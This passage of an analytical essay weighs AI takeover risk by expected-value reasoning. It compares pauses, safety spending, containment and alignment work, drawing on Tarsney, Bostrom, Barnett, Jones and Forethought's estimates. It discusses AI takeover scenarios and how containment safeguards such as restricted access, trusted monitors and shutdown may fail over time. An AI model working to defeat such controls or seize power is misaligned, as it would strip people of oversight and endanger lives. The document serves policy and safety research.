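Tarsney suggests a method that avoids this splitting problem within a single choice. It ranks an action's possible outcomes from worst to best and cuts the same amount of probability from each end. He then asks how much one would have to cut to reverse the decision. For the town choosing between medicine and a flood barrier with a 1% chance of saving lives, cutting about 0.8% from each end is enough to make the medicine better.

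Tarsney compares a million dollars of research on extinction risk with a health programme, and which is better depends heavily on the assumptions. Under pessimistic assumptions, the research might be better only because of possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Under optimistic ones, people might have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before they preferred the health programme. In the optimistic case, Tarsney assumes that a million dollars lowers the risk by one in ten million, and that space settlement and the other favourable conditions are each more likely than not. The probability is then small mainly because a million dollars can do so little, rather than because of doubts about the distant future.

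Tarsney has also looked for a principle, based on stochastic dominance, that would allow people to ignore some long shots but not others. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of total value and more likely to reach some. Suppose that factors outside anyone's control make the world's total value equally likely to be anything from zero to a million. A sure gain of 1 raises the chance of reaching 500,000 by one in a million. A one in a thousand chance of gaining 10,000 raises it by ten in a million. The long shot does better at almost every other level too, so even people who dislike long shots have a good reason to take it.

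Tarsney thinks the value of the rest of the universe is probably so uncertain that even people who reject fanaticism must reduce existential risk when doing so has the higher expected value. But he calls the case borderline, because other reasonable probabilities could reverse this conclusion.

### One donor's chance and the chance of permanence

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. They don't consider it fanatical to act on a chance of that size, since people wear helmets on 35-mile bicycle rides, which carry about a one in a million risk of death. A donor who gives $10,000 has only a one in ten billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill find few everyday decisions that depend on chances that small. (They give the total as $10 billion here, but one in ten billion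 follows from $1 billion.) Wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive might have about a one in a billion chance of saving the wearer's life, though they doubt that this is why people wear one.

The donor's chance is tiny mainly because the donation is small. If 100,000 people each gave $10,000, together they would have the one in 100,000 chance. If they all refused because their own chance was too small, the group would lose that chance. Greaves and MacAskill therefore trust their judgement about what society should do more than their intuitions about one person's tiny chance.

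A tiny chance that human control can be permanent is different, because adding donors doesn't raise it. If the chance is one in a billion, it stays one in a billion however many people donate. The table shows the chance that each effort prevents a takeover and that human control then lasts permanently.

| Effort | If permanence has a 10% chance | If permanence has a one in a billion chance |
|---|---:|---:|
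| One donor gives $10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 100,000 donors give $1 billion | 1 in a million | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Humanity prevents an otherwise certain takeover | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |

The charge of fanaticism is therefore much weaker against somebody who gives permanent control a 10% chance. They can reply that society as a whole would be relying on the kind of chance people often act on, such as the risk on a long bicycle ride. Somebody who gives it a one-in-a-billion chance can't reply this way, because even a perfect safety programme funded by everyone would almost certainly fail to bring about permanent control.

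Suppose both people advise humanity as a whole and ignore any chance below one in a million. The person whose estimate is 10% still expects prevention to gain about a hundred million years of human control on Earth. The person whose estimate is one in a billion now counts only the value of temporary control, such as the thousand years in the earlier example. That person also stops counting the far larger gain from possible space settlement, which had made such a small chance seem to matter.

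The probability of a takeover also matters. Grilo puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. If a takeover were that unlikely, even work that eliminated the risk would have at most a one in ten million chance of making a difference, however long human control lasted.

Someone could arrive at a 10% estimate for permanence by taking Finnveden and colleagues' lowest figure for the probability that lasting stability is feasible, 20%, and assuming that, if it is, humans who avoided a takeover would have a 50% chance of achieving it. The 50% figure is a guess about politics, so the forecasting objection applies to it. Still, to lower the estimate to one in a billion, a sceptic would have to be almost certain that permanent control is impossible or that people would never achieve it.

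One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for some of his more ambitious assumptions, such as a civilisation that expands at 80% of the speed of light. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

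## What each view implies for AI safety work

People who can't agree on such probabilities still have to decide whether to fund safety research and whether to slow AI down. A team that looks for signs of deception inside a model can do so without delaying anyone else's work, so its main cost is money. A law that stops companies from training more capable models also delays any good those models would have done, which may include saving lives.

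The delay view therefore weakens the case for slowing AI much more than the case for research. Suppose a research programme and a ten-year pause would each make a takeover one percentage point less likely, and that a takeover would kill everyone. Someone who expects human control to last a billion years on Earth, and to be worth twice as much as AI control, would value each at 500 trillion lives, which far outweighs the people who would die during ten years without AI medicine. Without that long future, each would save 80 million people alive today, in expectation. The research is still worth funding at the right price, but by delaying AI medicine, the pause may cause more deaths than it prevents.

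At $4,000 per life, $1 billion of bednets saves 250,000 people. Todd estimates that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies that $1 billion of safety work saves 800,000. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that the same money prevents an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 or higher, which implies a minimum of 80,000. So for people alive today, safety work might do three times as much good as bednets or only a third as much. It would do less good if many people survived a takeover.

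### Barnett's two trades

Barnett would delay AI by one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to cut it by one point. The one-year delay would save 800 million lives in expectation. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists 62.4 million deaths worldwide in 2024, and IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock* lists 63.1 million a year, both based on United Nations projections. Even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would save about thirteen times as many lives as it would lose.

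The second trade saves 80 million expected lives. Barnett's figure of nearly a billion people who would die during the ten years and might otherwise have been saved is too high. At the 2024 rate, 624 million people would die in ten years. If annual deaths keep rising by 738,000 each year, as they did between 2023 and 2024, about 670 million people would die in the ten years from 2026. The UN expects 123 million deaths a year by 2100, so a decade's deaths will reach a billion only later this century.

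AI wouldn't prevent all of these deaths either. Some people would still die in accidents and wars, and some illnesses might stay incurable. But Barnett's conclusion that the ten-year delay loses more lives than it saves still holds as long as AI would have prevented at least 13% of the deaths. For a delay to save as many lives as it loses, each year of it has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points if AI would have prevented all of the deaths, or 0.4 points if it would have prevented half.

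New treatments would also take time to reach patients, as Barnett himself notes in a reply to a commenter. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given the world MRI scanners, he says, because they depend on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. But this lag doesn't reduce the harm of a pause. If AI medicine takes fifteen years to reach people, a ten-year pause moves its arrival to year twenty-five, and people who die in between miss the treatments.

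Counting lives also gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at 20. Suppose AI medicine would give everyone six extra years, and people now have forty years left on average. Extinction would take 46 years from each person, while the delay would take six from each person who died during it. On those figures, the ten-year delay would save about as many years of life as it lost. Barnett's case for refusing the delay is strong if AI would cure ageing, but much weaker if AI would only improve hospital care.

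People might be able to get AI's medical benefits without its dangers. Guy Raveh suggested in a comment that developers could speed up specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett doubts this because he expects most of the benefit to come from general-purpose AI systems that can replace human workers in many jobs, and he thinks the qualities that make those systems useful also make them risky. If Raveh is right about even part of medicine, slowing the riskier systems would delay proportionally less medical progress.

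Barnett also opposes delay because he expects it to teach us very little. Cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. This is good evidence about failures that people can fix afterwards. When a plane crash kills hundreds of people, engineers change how they build the next plane, but a successful AI takeover might leave no human engineers in charge. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that people adapt more easily when change is gradual. So this history supports releasing AI and learning from it, but not necessarily releasing it faster.

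### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the same problem in years of life. He counts only people who already exist and compares them to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. He assumes they have forty years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 years.

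If people can only launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only twenty more years, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure is a reason to distrust average life expectancy as a guide. Bostrom notes that x could also be the share of humanity that dies. The average would then rise slightly if 97% of people died at once and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models partly address this problem by giving less weight to extra years in an already long life.

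*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by two percentage points. But if a constant 2.5% of people die each year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, the expected loss is also two points, so there is little to gain by waiting. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's wait gains five points and loses 1.25. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from the paper.

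| Fall in risk per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is best when progress in reducing risk is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because most of the risk soon disappears.

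These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high for the first few years of a delay. At one in forty a year, 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year, over three times the real number. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of forty remaining years of life, but most people die in old age. With the actual rate of about 0.78% in his formula, the eight-month wait becomes eleven years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

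Bostrom also argues that a pause would be most useful once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with safety work. Before then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In one of his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. A pause of a few months or years at this stage captures most of the benefit. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down just before releasing it widely.

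The apparent reversal between Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers comes from whom he counts. In 2003 he mostly counted everyone who might ever live, and he valued a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at ten million years of delay. In the 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he leaves future generations for later work. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But a reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently from Bostrom, says that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people once everything is taken into account, though doing so might be one part of a more plausible view.

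### Spending without future generations

Governments can also spend more on safety without slowing AI. The economist Charles Jones considers how much would be worthwhile in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population.

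His main example has a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. If people spend a share s of output every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

**0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.9s)**

Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of output a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million runs of the model with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%, the best share averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the best share in the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

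But these results don't fit the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to them. The model, at least in the March 2025 version, appears to measure the value of life in years of income but to count ten years of spending as one. Correcting this changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would.

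With the correction, a 1% risk justifies no spending in the main example, just as Jones finds for a 0.1% risk. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of output a year, which is what he originally found for a 0.5% risk. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so people who accept those figures can still use his model to argue for very large budgets.

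Jones's general approach doesn't depend on the exact share. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think the longtermist argument goes too far for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A finance ministry could fund safety research on cost-benefit grounds without taking a position on how long humans will stay in control.

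Whether to accept the risk depends on how much people value what AI could give them. Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if some risk remained. They get a different result only if they assume that wellbeing can rise without limit as people grow richer. If wellbeing has a ceiling, AI can add less to a world that is already comfortable, but extinction would be just as great a loss.

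### How the method affects what happens next

Two measures can be equally good at preventing a takeover this decade but leave humans with very different chances of keeping control afterwards. Let p be the chance of a takeover this decade, and q the chance that humans who avoid one go on to secure lasting control worth having. The chance of a good long-run result is (1 − p) × q, and a measure can change either factor.

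A pause mainly affects p. If safety work lowers a 20% risk by a tenth during a one-year pause, the risk is still 18% when the pause ends. If researchers learn nothing, people gain only the extra year. They might even end up worse off, because companies could keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance suddenly when it ended.

How long a pause can last depends on who imposes it. The leading company can pause only until a rival catches up, which Bostrom thinks would currently take a few months. A government can pause its own companies' work for longer, but it might exempt its military and so shift the work towards weapons. An international ban could last longest, but it could also become permanent by accident or require an enforcement system that a dictator later used.

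Containment means using an AI system without trusting it. Its developers might limit what it can access, have weaker but trusted systems check its work, and shut it down if it misbehaves. If these safeguards have a 1% chance of failing each year, they have about a 90% chance of lasting ten years but almost no chance of lasting a thousand. They may also become less effective as AI improves, particularly if it improves quickly. Containment is therefore most useful for gaining time to find something better, and for getting useful work out of dangerous systems in the meantime.

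Solving alignment could raise q as well as lower p, because trustworthy AI systems could help people align later systems and enforce agreements that keep rivals from racing. But this depends on what people have solved. A method that works on one kind of model may fail on the next, and an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly could help that owner seize power.

Suppose the chance of takeover (p) and the chance of a good long-run result if there is no takeover (q) both start at 10%. The overall chance of a good result is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A pause that cuts p to 9% and leaves q alone raises that overall chance by 0.1 percentage points. An alignment method that cuts p by the same amount and also raises q to 12% adds 1.9 points, about nineteen times as much. If a global ban cut p to 9% but created an enforcement system that lowered q to 9.8%, the overall chance of a good result would fall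 slightly, even though takeover had become less likely.

### What to work on

People who think preventing AI takeover can secure the long-term future have the most reason to concentrate on the first dangerous systems. In their view, containment and a well-timed pause can justify almost any sacrifice if they lead to something more durable. They also have reason to work on institutions that would make human control last, since avoiding a takeover at first would not be enough to secure that future.

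The delay view favours different work depending on why control is expected to end. If every new generation of AI brings its own risk, safety methods need to carry over to later generations. Thorstad's model implies that removing the first generation's risk gains only one more generation of control, while halving a 10% risk in every generation gains ten. Correcting one model's unwanted behaviour is closer to removing a single generation's risk, while a reliable way for people to check systems more capable than themselves is closer to reducing the risk in every generation.

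If humans are more likely to lose control through gradual disempowerment than through a sudden seizure of power, the most useful safeguards may be government policies that have little to do with misbehaving AI. Governments could give citizens a share of AI profits that doesn't depend on having a job, and ensure that humans keep some power over armies and courts. They could also regularly test whether officials can still overrule the systems that advise them. Safety research that only aims to prevent a sudden seizure of power would do little to reduce this risk.

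Some people think that humans will lose control whatever anyone does, and that the result will be the same whenever it happens. If they are right, safety work can benefit only people who live before the loss of control. They should still fund safety research that saves present lives cheaply, but they have much less reason to accept a long delay.

The choice of successors matters most to those who expect temporary control to have permanent effects. They would study which values an AI system keeps when it reflects, how to tell whether AI systems can suffer, and how people could hand over power without being manipulated. They would also try to keep bad arrangements from becoming permanent, for example by opposing permanent claims to other star systems. Giving AI systems decent goals could also make a takeover much less bad if containment fails, though it wouldn't make one less likely.

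Alignment research that carries over to later systems is valuable on nearly all of these views. It protects people alive today, lowers risks that would otherwise return, and helps people give successors the goals they intended. The value of long pauses depends most on which view is right, since they are worth almost any sacrifice if human control would be permanent but may do more harm than good if it wouldn't.

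### Forethought's two kinds of impact

Researchers at Forethought divide safety work in much the same way. Work has "takeover impact" if it makes a takeover less likely, and this impact is larger if the futures without a takeover are better. Work has "trajectory impact" if it improves those futures, and this impact is larger if a takeover is less likely. The researchers assign a value of 0 to a future after a takeover and 1 to the best achievable future.

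Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, each estimate how good the future would be on average if there were no takeover. For each of three possible dates for the full automation of AI research, they multiply four probabilities: that no tiny group gains extreme power, that no war or engineered disease ruins the future, that people with good enough values have power, and that those people reflect well and combine their different views successfully.

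| AI research fully automated in | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's four probabilities for 2045 are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14.)

Mia and Will both give the highest value to AI arriving in 2035. If it arrives by 2027, they worry more that a small group will use it to seize power. Mia puts the risk of a coup in a world dominated by the United States at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. If AI arrives in 2045, China is more likely to dominate, which they expect would make extreme concentration of power more likely. Their estimates differ mainly because of the hurdle about values. Mia gives the world a 55% to 65% chance of clearing it, while Will gives it 14% to 20%, partly because he suspects that very few sets of values would be good enough.

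The researchers describe this as a rough note and say some of the numbers are guesses. They admit that their simplifying assumptions are too strong. One is that a future has hardly any value unless it is close to the best possible. Another is that nobody can improve what happens after a takeover, which rules out giving AI systems better goals in case they seize power.

On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. The researchers think experienced people who can start immediately might meet this condition. They advise funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a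 year or two. More time would allow new organisations to grow and might let funders hire many trustworthy AI researchers. For work on improving futures without a takeover, they tentatively favour focusing on 2045, when they expect such futures to be more likely.

### One point against one point

Suppose AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 and the chance of a takeover is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Cutting that chance to 9% raises expected value by 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 on Mia's estimate and by 0.01 × 0.068 = 0.00068 on Will's. Raising the value of futures without a takeover by 0.01 adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 on either estimate. This improvement is therefore worth about three times as much as the cut in takeover risk on Mia's estimate, and about thirteen times as much on Will's.

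A point of improvement is worth more than a point of prevention whenever the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher than the value of the future that follows. If the chance of a takeover were 90%, a point of improvement would gain only 0.001. Prevention would then be better on Mia's estimate, but improvement would still be slightly better on Will's.

But a point of prevention may be much harder or easier to achieve than a point of improvement. Raising Will's estimate from 0.068 to 0.078 would mean making the average future 15% better, and nobody knows what that would cost. If the same money could buy either 1.3 points of prevention or a tenth of a point of improvement, he should value them about equally.

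The comparison also changes if an AI-controlled future has positive value. If that value is 0.05 on the same scale, prevention gains 0.01 × (0.27 − 0.05) = 0.0022 on Mia's estimate, a little less than before, and 0.00018 on Will's, about a quarter of the original figure. If the value is 0.1, prevention still helps on Mia's estimate but makes the long-run future worse on Will's.

None of these figures includes people alive today. If a takeover would kill everyone, cutting its probability by one percentage point also saves 80 million of them in expectation, while better institutions for the distant future might save hardly any. Someone who expects both kinds of long-run gain to fade to nothing over time would therefore put takeover prevention first.
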